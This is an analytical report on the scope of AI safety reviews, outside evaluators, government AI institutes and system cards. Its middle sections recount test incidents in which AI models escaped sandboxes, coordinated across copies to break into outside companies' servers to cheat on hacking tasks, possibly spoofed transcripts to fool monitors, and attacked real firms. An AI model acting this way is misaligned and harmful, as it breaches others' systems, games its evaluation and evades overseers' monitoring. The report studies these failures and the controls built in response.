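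Apps for undressing people existed before Grok, but they were not part of a large social network and did not post the results under the victim's own photograph. A reviewer limited to marginal risk might have objected to counting Grok's images because of those apps. Under OpenAI's net-new test, which takes scale into account, the difference would count.

In the Canadian case, OpenAI had a warning, and the killer made all the decisions that followed. Testing ChatGPT's replies would not have shown how the company handled such warnings, because a model can refuse every violent request while staff misjudge what the requests mean. The reviewer would have needed a remit covering the referral procedure as well as the model. OpenAI could then have tested the staff who make these decisions on old conversations, some from people who went on to attack someone and many more from people who did not, and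 counted how often they missed an attacker or referred someone who never attacked anyone. The reviewer could also have asked what the company would do if a user it had banned came back.

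## Harm done while a model is being tested

A release review comes too late to prevent harm a model does before release, and it may never happen if the company doesn't release the model. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, a research model it never intended to release broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that Claude models had entered other companies' systems during tests.

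### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must exploit a flaw in software to retrieve a hidden answer. When it first disclosed the incident, OpenAI (2026) explained that the testers had left off protections that come with the public versions of the models so they could measure the most the models could do. The testers believed this was safe because the models worked in an isolated environment with no direct internet access.

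Some of the models escaped the test environment and searched other companies' computers for answers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also took over an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI's customers lost no data.

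The models were mostly trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and some tasks may have had no known solution. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another during the incident. Each copy was supposed to work alone. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, noze's summary of an independent inquiry by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 copies exchanged messages and 700 joined the attack. Some copies wrote that the attack was unethical and stayed out of it.

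In late May, an OpenAI team noticed models messaging one another and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not know how significant this was. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI noticed it, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI says it discovered the problem through a security alert on 19 July, which led it to connect its models to the break-in a day later. However, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, OpenAI claims to have learned of the problem only when Hugging Face told it.

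### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases, and the company found a fourth in August. All four happened in hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Anthropic and the partner thought the exercises had no internet connection, and Claude's instructions included this claim, but a setup mistake had left a connection open.

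In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target, and got into a database holding several hundred rows of the company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which fifteen real systems installed within about an hour. The model then entered a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into an unrelated firm's application but stopped when it concluded that the firm was real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had also broken into outside systems in January, six months before anyone looked for such incidents. The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed anything.

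The first three cases involved only six of the 141,006 runs, about one in 23,500. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. A random sample of 1,000 of those runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. Anthropic later widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

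Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a fault in the models, because Claude had been told that everything it could reach was part of a simulation. By September it had changed its mind, concluding in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had been reckless about the harm they might do. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with clearer signs that the targets were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

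The change of diagnosis also matters for release reviews, because an open internet connection is a problem in one test environment, while a model's recklessness remains when customers use it. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Still, its reviewers had released Mythos 5 and Opus 4.7 after audits that gave no warning of anything this severe.

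Other companies had similar trouble. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* notes that Meta disclosed its models had reached real organisations during tests, and The Indian Express reported in September 2026 that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies. Because four large developers were involved, a shared mistake explains the incidents better than one company's carelessness. They had probably all trusted their test environments too much.

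### Why the rules concentrated on release

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards during development only for models at the "Critical" level, with a partial exception for large-scale use inside the company.

Leaving out harm during testing was reasonable when models mostly answered questions. A chatbot in a laboratory could hurt outsiders only if staff acted on its answers, while a released one could reach hundreds of millions of people. Testers also had a good reason to remove some protections, because they learn very little about a model's hacking skill if it refuses to hack. Hacking exercises looked harmless because all their targets were fictional.

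OpenAI also considered cost when deciding where to use its automated monitors, which read a model's reasoning for signs of trouble. It concentrated them on the work it considered riskiest, mainly its staff's use of models and its largest training runs, and did not run them on the tests that led to the break-in. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, explained that it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

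The argument for removing protections during a test applies only to those that change what the model does, such as refusals and filters, and not to a monitor that only watches. OpenAI could have measured the models' full hacking ability with the monitors on. It later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face.

OpenAI also found that the model was over 100 times less likely to attack surrounding infrastructure when it ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. In July 2026, people outside the company therefore had less protection from OpenAI's tests than from its products.

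Another problem with the framework's rule for development was that a company learns whether a model is "Critical" by testing it, so safeguards that begin at that level can't protect anyone from that test. The company has to estimate the model's danger beforehand, from its size or from how its predecessors behaved, and prepare for the estimate to be too low.

### What OpenAI changed between August and November

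On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for Astra, which had played no part in the break-in. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Eleven days later, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. In this stage of training, a model learns from scores. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any part of development over safety.

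OpenAI confirmed on 1 September that Astra was "Critical", the first of its models to reach that level. The framework would have required safeguards during Astra's development even without the attack on Hugging Face, so the break-in does not explain all of the August changes. OpenAI told reporters that the new measures were not a direct reaction to the break-in.

But one change went further than the framework required. OpenAI now monitors every training run and test in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, although it had rated that model only "High". If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the work.

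This monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing as the models being monitored. That is a lot for a company short of computing power, but the percentage applies only to the work being monitored. If tests took up 5% of OpenAI's computing, monitoring them would add about 1% to the total.

OpenAI's new monitors soon detected a research model with limited internet access, and the company again paused training and testing of its most capable models, from 20 September to 1 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). The barriers had failed a second time, but this time OpenAI's own monitoring caught the failure.

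On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This is close to what Feakins and colleagues had asked for, a safety argument that starts during development. OpenAI treats a full safety case as something to work towards, because it doubts that anyone can yet make one for AI that is as rigorous as those in aviation.

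OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. EconoTimes reports that a model and its safeguards must now pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

| Stage | Before the July incident | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Framework safeguards only at "Critical"; monitors on many training runs but not all tests | No live internet access in training; monitors on all activity by frontier research models; automatic pause if one gets online |
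| Use by OpenAI's staff | Partial coverage by the framework; monitors on most use of coding agents | Tests of the model's behaviour and of the monitors first; monitors on all use of tools |
| Public release | Framework safeguards from "High" upwards | Further tests, a review of alerts from staff use, and testing by outsiders |

Staff use of a model deserves its own review because it reveals problems that short tests miss. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long tasks. Limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that pre-release tests had not caught, and OpenAI suspended access. But the models employees use have access to the internet and company systems, so this stage can also harm outsiders.

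In practice, the monitors cover more harms than the framework does, because they check for unauthorised actions regardless of how much damage those actions cause. If a reviewer can stop a run over a small break-in, they don't have to argue that it could lead to thousands of deaths.

Some evidence suggests that Astra itself behaves better. OpenAI built a test with decoy targets, based on the hardest ExploitGym tasks. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get into the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI designed the test after seeing how the earlier models had failed, and Astra might still misbehave when given a different kind of opportunity.

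### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own hacking tests. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning for several weeks, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). These pauses are in tension with what the company had told the press. In mid-August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's position that its guardrails prevented the behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's.

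A new system now watches tests as they run, blocks attempts to leave the test environment and alerts a person. Anthropic had already tightened security around its training and its staff's use of Claude that spring, but it wrote that this work had "missed" evaluations, above all those run by third parties. It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to follow some new practices:

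- Check before every test that the environment is isolated, and allow no internet access by default.
- Confirm that the task has a solution.
- Tell the model which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions instead of descriptions of the environment.
- Monitor the model throughout, and end the exercise if it goes outside those limits.

The second practice could have helped at OpenAI too, because much of the trouble there involved tasks that no model had solved. Its drawback is that testers may learn less about the upper limit of a model's ability, since nobody can confirm in advance that a problem beyond all existing models has a solution.

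Monitoring also has limits. When Anthropic ran its after-the-fact monitors on the old transcripts, they missed the Mythos 5 incident because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. The new blocking system caught this behaviour reliably. In a simulated version of the same exercise, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30% of the time, so Anthropic still needs both the barriers and the monitors.

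### How far research ethics applies

OpenAI and Anthropic ran their tests partly to decide which safeguards their models needed, but the tests put outsiders at risk. The tests therefore needed a review of their own, just as an ethics board reviews a drug trial before it starts because the trial can hurt people.

The Common Rule's exclusion of long-range effects would not have been the obstacle here, because it covers the effects of applying a study's findings, and this harm came from running the test. This harm resembles the risk to a vaccine volunteer's family, which SACHRP wanted review boards to consider.

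However, a hacking test has no human subjects, so an ethics board would have had no reason to see the plan. Hugging Face also had not volunteered to take part. A board may accept some side effects in a drug trial because researchers can't learn what the drug does without giving it to somebody. A hacking test can achieve its purpose without touching any outside computer, so a tester has no comparable reason to accept a break-in at an uninvolved company.

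### Whether the law would have counted these harms

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act applies during development as well as after release, and the Hugging Face incident involved two kinds of conduct on its list, loss of control and an unsupervised cyberattack. But the harm was too small to qualify. As far as is known, the break-in injured nobody, and the private data taken is very unlikely to have been worth $1 billion. Under the single-incident rule, a regulator can't add several break-ins together to reach that sum.

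According to noze, METR's inquiry found that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. If the models faked them to deceive OpenAI's monitors, OpenAI may have had to report the incident to the state even though nobody was hurt.

The Act also requires large developers to assess what could happen, and the incidents may have more effect on that requirement. Before July, a company might have called a catastrophic attack from inside a sealed test unforeseeable, but it would struggle to defend that claim now.

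European incident rules fit the size of the harm better, because a serious cybersecurity breach can be reportable even if nobody dies. But they are harder to apply to a model that is still being tested, because the duties fall on companies that put models on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to sell the model mainly responsible. The case for applying them to GPT-5.6 Sol is stronger, because it was already a product and had copied some private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset.

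When California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the complaint's caption cited the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, neither of which has a threshold of 50 victims. The state alleges at least 80 incidents, of which OpenAI had disclosed only 28, and claims that models entered the systems of government agencies, schools and small businesses, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). Although these are allegations, the case shows how a general law can cover harm that the specialised one leaves out. Unlike a lawsuit, which usually follows the damage, a safety review is supposed to happen beforehand.

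Legislators could instead regulate the test environment. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers to secure the systems they control. An inspector could check whether a test was properly isolated and monitored, and would not have to estimate how many people the model might kill if it escaped.

*California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents* (Mills, 2026) reports that on the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during pre-release testing. If "pre-release" covers only models that OpenAI plans to release, the evaluators would not have monitored the model that led the attack on Hugging Face.

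## Who sets the brief of outside evaluators

A company that hires or hosts an outside evaluator usually has a lot of influence over what the evaluator looks for, because it owns the model and decides how much of it others may see. Evaluators who work for a government get their remit from ministers, who can change it.

### METR's review of gpt-oss-120b

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Anyone can download its weights and train it further, and OpenAI can't take back the downloaded copies. Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests gives little protection, since a criminal can train the refusals away.

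Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI trained it to stop refusing requests and to get better at biology and hacking, then tested whether the result reached the "High" level in its Preparedness Framework. It invited METR and other outsiders to review the method. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that few organisations outside the big AI companies could run such experiments, so it was more productive for outsiders to check the work than to repeat it.

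METR called the scope "intentionally narrow". OpenAI would consider a recommendation only if it met three conditions:

- It improved the tests, either by getting the model to show more of its dangerous abilities or by adding new evaluations.
- It was relevant to catastrophic risk.
- OpenAI could carry it out within 14 business days, using data it could obtain.

An earlier version of the guidelines had also invited suggestions about safeguards.

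METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the weights or what the model could do overall. The experiments covered biological and chemical weapons and cybersecurity, but not AI self-improvement, the third category OpenAI tracks. OpenAI also did not ask about attackers with more money or skill than it had assumed. METR's example is a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and then publishes the new weights for others to build on.

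The 14-day limit has a practical justification, because advice that nobody can follow before a release does not improve that release. But the limit also excluded any weakness in the tests that would take a month to fix, however serious, even though OpenAI could have released the model a month later. Since nobody can recall the model once it is released, a delay would have done little harm compared with a mistake.

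METR made 17 recommendations and marked six of them as urgent.

| Kind of recommendation | Made | Carried out, by METR's count |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the model to show its full ability | 7 | 5 |
| Extra tests | 6 | 2 |
| Safeguards | 1 | 0 |
| Other information | 3 | 1 |

That adds up to eight, while OpenAI counted nine. The difference may come from METR's request for clear criteria for rating a model "High", which METR marked as only partly met. METR considered the other five urgent recommendations done.

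The criteria mattered because a single test might have decided the rating. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, had beaten the expert baseline on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which measures whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures. METR asked what result would lead to a "High" rating, and why. OpenAI answered that it uses a "holistic process". When METR asked again, OpenAI said it did have "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them, its reasons for them or how it had registered them. Setting thresholds in advance is a good way to stop a company from changing them after it sees the scores, but outsiders can't confirm that the thresholds stayed the same if they never see them.

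OpenAI later wrote that the reviewers had found important gaps and that these "were addressed", which is a rosier account than METR's.

### What a reader can conclude from such a review

The review is good evidence that the tests improved. For instance, OpenAI reran its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA because the old one had overstated their performance. But the review doesn't show that METR thought the model was safe or the release wise, since nobody asked METR to judge either.

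Suppose, as an invented example, that there was a 10% chance that an attacker of the kind OpenAI had in mind could make the model dangerous, and that the original tests would miss this 30% of the time but never raise a false alarm. If the model passes, the remaining chance of danger is about 3.2%, or about 1.6% if METR's advice cuts the miss rate to 15%. The review would then have halved the remaining risk from that kind of attacker, but it would not have changed the risk from the biology start-up.

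A newspaper reader who learns that "independent experts reviewed the model's safety" will probably assume that the review covered both.

### Limits on publishing, access and time

An evaluator may be allowed to look for a harm but not to report it. METR reviewed gpt-oss-120b under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account to OpenAI for approval. METR says its conclusions did not change, but OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between a draft of the company's paper and the published version. That reference concerned the thresholds, the only urgent issue still unresolved.

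When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report. OpenAI says it reviews such reports for confidentiality and accuracy. The contract excerpts it has published give it broader control, requiring OpenAI's written approval before publication and treating the evaluator's own work as confidential. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the results.

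A short testing period can limit which harms outside evaluators can assess, even when no rule excludes any. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, and Britain's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is long enough to run existing tests, but too short to study user dependence that takes months to develop.

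The EU Code asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels. At the lowest, evaluators can only query the model and receive little information about it. At the highest, they can inspect its internal workings, retrain it and read comprehensive information about how the company built and tested it. More access makes evaluators less likely to miss a dangerous ability, but it also gives them more confidential information that could leak. The proposal concerns dangerous capabilities, so even the highest level would not by itself bring bias or job losses into scope.

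### Britain removes bias from its institute's remit

When the British government founded its institute in 2023, it listed biased outputs and systemic discrimination among the societal effects the institute might evaluate. In February 2025, the government announced that the institute would no longer focus on bias or free speech. It wanted the institute to concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and it created a team with the Home Office to work on criminal misuse. Kyle, the technology secretary, said the institute's work would not change.

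The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, warned that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle might now go unaddressed, and said it was unclear who else had a plan for them. Kyle answered that his department handled bias elsewhere, but that did not settle who had a plan for these harms.

In practice, the new limit excluded less than the institute's name suggests. In December 2025, researchers from the institute and several universities published a study in *Science* in which they used 19 language models to try to change the political views of nearly 77,000 people. That month the institute also reported on how many people in Britain use AI for emotional support. It was therefore still studying political persuasion, which OpenAI had dropped from its framework, and the beginnings of emotional dependence. The limit affected work on bias more, perhaps because ministers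 had named bias specifically.

### The American centre and the NIST framework

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The department told it to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that could threaten national security, and to focus on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. He wanted the centre to help American companies innovate while keeping their systems secure.

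Whether a harm is included depends mostly on whether it concerns national security. The standard of evidence suggested by the word "demonstrable" doesn't explain the selection. Obermeyer's team demonstrated racial bias in a widely used product and measured it to a tenth of a percentage point, yet such bias is left out. Biosecurity is on the list, although nobody has yet demonstrated an epidemic caused with a chatbot's help.

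The centre does measure political slant when the model is Chinese. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House asked the centre to study whether Chinese models follow the Communist Party's talking points. The centre's evaluation of the Chinese company DeepSeek that September found that DeepSeek's models repeated such claims about four times as often as American models did. One can argue on security grounds for treating a rival government's propaganda differently from an American company's bias, but the evaluation shows that a government laboratory can test a model's politics when asked.

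The same plan directed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent agency, to revise its AI Risk Management Framework to "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The framework is a voluntary guide that organisations use to find and handle risks. The administration's reason for the change was that AI should respect free speech and pursue objective truth instead of what it called social engineering agendas.

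The argument is most persuasive for misinformation. People disagree about what is false, and a standards agency that seems to take sides may lose the trust it needs for its technical work, though deleting any subject from the guide is also a political choice. The argument is much weaker for climate, where the harm starts with electricity use that a company can measure with a meter.

Critics had objected to earlier changes of the same kind. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed AI safety, responsible AI and fairness from what it expected of the scientists working with the old institute, and had added reducing "ideological bias". One of those scientists, speaking anonymously, predicted that ordinary people would end up with unfair and unsafe systems.

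The deletion could have effects well beyond Washington because other rules refer to the framework, although it does not forbid anyone to assess these harms. Colorado's 2024 law on algorithmic discrimination, as passed, offered companies a defence if they followed the framework's latest version. It is unclear how much a reviser would have to cut. The 2023 text recommends diverse teams, which is plainly a reference to diversity, but it also treats managing harmful bias as part of trustworthy AI, and a reviser could reasonably keep that.

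The plan set no deadline, and NIST had not published a revised framework by the end of 2025. Both government testers have continued to work with companies within their security remits. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* credits the company's partnerships with them for concrete improvements to its systems. The work it mentions covers frontier capabilities and safeguards against biological misuse.

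### An audit of the company instead of the model

The January 2026 auditing proposal by Brundage and colleagues would stop companies from limiting each review to the risks that suit them. One of its four kinds of risk, "emergent social phenomena", includes addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. In April 2025, OpenAI had no release test that would catch a sycophantic model, and an auditor with that remit could have found this out by asking.

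For each kind of risk, the auditor would verify the company's claims and compare its systems and practices with its own policies, the law and the best practice in the industry. This works well for information security, which has plenty of standards. Emotional dependence is harder, because OpenAI has published no pass mark for its tests. An auditor could confirm that the scores are accurate but would have no agreed standard for judging whether they are good enough. The proposal lets auditors define their own measures, which would help if companies accepted them.

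Brundage and colleagues also want the audit to cover the whole organisation, including its computers, its staff's use of models and how it makes decisions. A model can pass every test while the company running it has poor security or ignores its safety team. The Tumbler Ridge case was an organisational failure, in which the weak point was OpenAI's referral rule.

The proposal has four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice, and the authors recommend it as a minimum for frontier AI. The second, in which auditors see more private information and rely less on the company's word, is their near-term goal for the leading developers. At the fourth, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to audit at the top two levels.

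Auditors would disclose their financial ties, and standard terms would stop companies from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A new body, modelled on the one that oversees financial auditors in the United States, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. These rules matter for the scope of audits as well as their honesty, because when companies can choose among auditors, the auditor with the shortest list of harms has an advantage.

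### METR's report on four companies

For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and private information about how staff used and monitored the models. The review ran on a calendar schedule rather than being tied to model releases, so it could include models that the companies had not released and might never release.

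METR looked for one danger, which it called a rogue deployment, where a group of AI agents runs on its own without anyone's knowledge or permission. It asked whether the agents had the means, motive and opportunity. It concluded that they plausibly could have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them robust against a serious effort to stop them. The break-in at Hugging Face a few months later suggests METR chose a danger worth looking for.

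The report thus widened the remit from single models to whole companies, but it did not deal with users, people in photographs, or jobs.

The companies had no right to approve the public report, which METR rightly considered an improvement. But they could redact private information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged the redaction highly relevant to the conclusions. Any company could also have left the pilot unannounced before approving the use of its information. METR openly acknowledged that, because it depends on good relations with the companies, it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

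Leaving out weak claims is good practice. Letting companies withdraw without disclosure is more worrying, because a company that disliked its private report could have withdrawn, and readers would have seen a report on three companies without learning that a fourth had taken part.

### OpenAI's embedded assessors

After the break-in at Hugging Face, Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and in September 2026 Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would give them "employee-like access". That month GovAI, an AI policy research group, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. The paper recommended that such assessments run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, and that they cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models.

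OpenAI set out its own priorities for outside assessment on 22 September. As Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, the first was to have outsiders assess its safety cases, and the second was to test its safeguards, including those against help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. However, the company chooses which claims its safety case makes. An assessor can show that a claim is false, but has less to test if the company made no claim about a harm. OpenAI did say it wanted assessors to "identify risks we may have missed".

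OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November. They cover similar subjects, judging by their own statements and the passages of OpenAI's announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

| Assessor | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert human control during training, testing or staff use, and whether anyone could detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
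| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is planned | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | Six weeks from early December; no payment from OpenAI |

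The assessments fit the failures of July 2026 well because they cover training and staff use, so they can include a model that OpenAI never intends to sell, like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face. None of them covers emotional dependence, bias or effects on workers.

The developer and the outside evaluator first agree on a subject, and the evaluator then has some freedom within it. METR's arrangement is the clearest example, because METR can choose what to search for, but only within one training run and the agreed access. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce can widen its scope by asking for more access as it goes, which OpenAI may grant or refuse. Transluce will then publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusal affected its conclusions.

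If Transluce and OpenAI disagree about access, redactions or other conditions, Transluce first raises the dispute with its contact at OpenAI. It can then go to the company's executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or it can go to the committee directly. There is no outside arbitrator. Transluce describes the committee as independent. The committee will receive the unredacted report, so somebody with authority over the company will at least know what the public version leaves out.

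Transluce will see at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it may not publish results about such models, a restriction directly relevant to the July incident. If Transluce found that one of these models would attack outside computers, it could tell the committee, but the owners of those computers would not hear about it from Transluce.

Apollo's terms similarly prevent it from publishing something it learned from talking to an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can at least report the refusal. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the limits of its work in public as essential to the deal. This seems right, since METR's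 gpt-oss review was useful largely because METR listed what it had not been asked.

Critics told NPR that the access falls well short of Altman's promise (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026), and Transluce itself says the access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to staff and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

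Von Arx's complaint is partly about scope, because evaluators learn from colleagues about problems outside their brief. An assessor who was asked about subversion and could speak only to approved contacts would probably never have heard of the doubts testers had about GPT-4o in April 2025.

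## What system cards report, and slow harms to society

People who want to know how risky a new model is are more likely to read its system card than an assessor's report or the company's safety framework. A system card is the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Describing a harm in a card does not give anyone the power to stop a release because of it. Developers can therefore report harms in cards that their own reviewers are not allowed to count, as OpenAI did in 2023.

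### From model cards to system cards

System cards grew out of *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues. The paper proposed that developers publish a page or two with every trained model, stating who should use it, for what, and which uses to avoid. The card would also break down the model's accuracy by age, sex, skin type and combinations of these, because a good average can hide very bad results for one group. In one of the paper's examples, a model wrongly detected smiles in photographs of older men much more often than in photographs of other people.

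Mitchell's team also asked developers to identify whom the model might harm, how likely the harm was and how bad it would be. A developer who could not determine these things was supposed to write that it had considered them but did not know. This would let readers distinguish harms the developer had considered from those it had overlooked.

The proposal suited single-purpose models such as smile detectors, which have few uses, but nobody can list everyone a general-purpose model might affect. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) still tried to cover a broad range of harms. It discussed weapons, hacking, bias and privacy, and had short sections on the economy and on what OpenAI called acceleration.

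The economic section warned that automation could displace workers, eventually even in fields that require years of training, such as legal services, but it did not estimate how many workers would be affected.

The section on acceleration describes OpenAI's worry that releasing GPT-4 would make rivals hurry and cut corners on safety. OpenAI asked expert forecasters how different ways of launching the model would affect this competition. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the acceleration, and so would a quieter launch. These were only forecasts, but they show that a developer can at least study how a release will affect the rest of the industry.

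Companies did not always publish system cards on time. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google promised to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations and risks, but it released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a card. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that a card was "forthcoming", but it had still not appeared a week later.

For large developers, California's law now guarantees some public account of weapons risk at release, but none of bias or job losses.

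### What the newest cards contain

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, opens with seven highlights, none of which is about the economy. They cover hacking, AI self-improvement, alignment, attempts to get around the models' refusals, awareness of being tested, evasion of monitoring, and protection against people who train other models on OpenAI's outputs. Mowshowitz (2026) goes through them in turn in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

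OpenAI still lists acceleration, but now means speeding up AI research. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model it has released that it rates "High" for this. In 2023 the worry was that a launch would make competitors less careful, which could happen even if the model didn't help researchers at all.

The table shows how OpenAI, Anthropic and Google deal with nine kinds of harm. "Not rated" means none of the three companies treats the harm as one of the main dangers to rate before a release.

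| Harm | With recent models | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | All three test for it and rate it | Safety frameworks |
| Cyberattacks | All three test for it | Safety frameworks |
| Users' wellbeing | OpenAI and Anthropic run tests | OpenAI's 2025 estimates of users in distress |
| Bias | Anthropic runs tests; OpenAI published stereotype scores for GPT-5 | Tests by academics |
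| Manipulation | Google rates it; Anthropic tests for help with influence campaigns | OpenAI's usage rules |
| The model's own welfare | Anthropic assesses it | Claude's ability to end abusive chats |
| Jobs | Not rated | Anthropic's and OpenAI's economic research |
| Environment | Not rated | Google's estimate of energy per prompt |
| Concentration of power | Not rated | Anthropic's constitution for Claude |

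Test results do not always settle what a reviewer should do. In the biology tests for Claude Mythos 5.2, 16 people worked on a task involving viruses that infect bacteria, and 13 said they could not have finished it in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for an earlier Claude model. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic's decision not to raise the model's biology rating, but complained that nobody outside the company knew what result would have raised it.

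A number does make a claim easier to correct. On 22 September OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's health scores because it had run the tests with the wrong settings. The corrected score on the test designed for clinicians' work was 64.7, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. It would be much harder to tell if the 2023 warning about displaced workers was wrong, because the warning gave no quantity or date.

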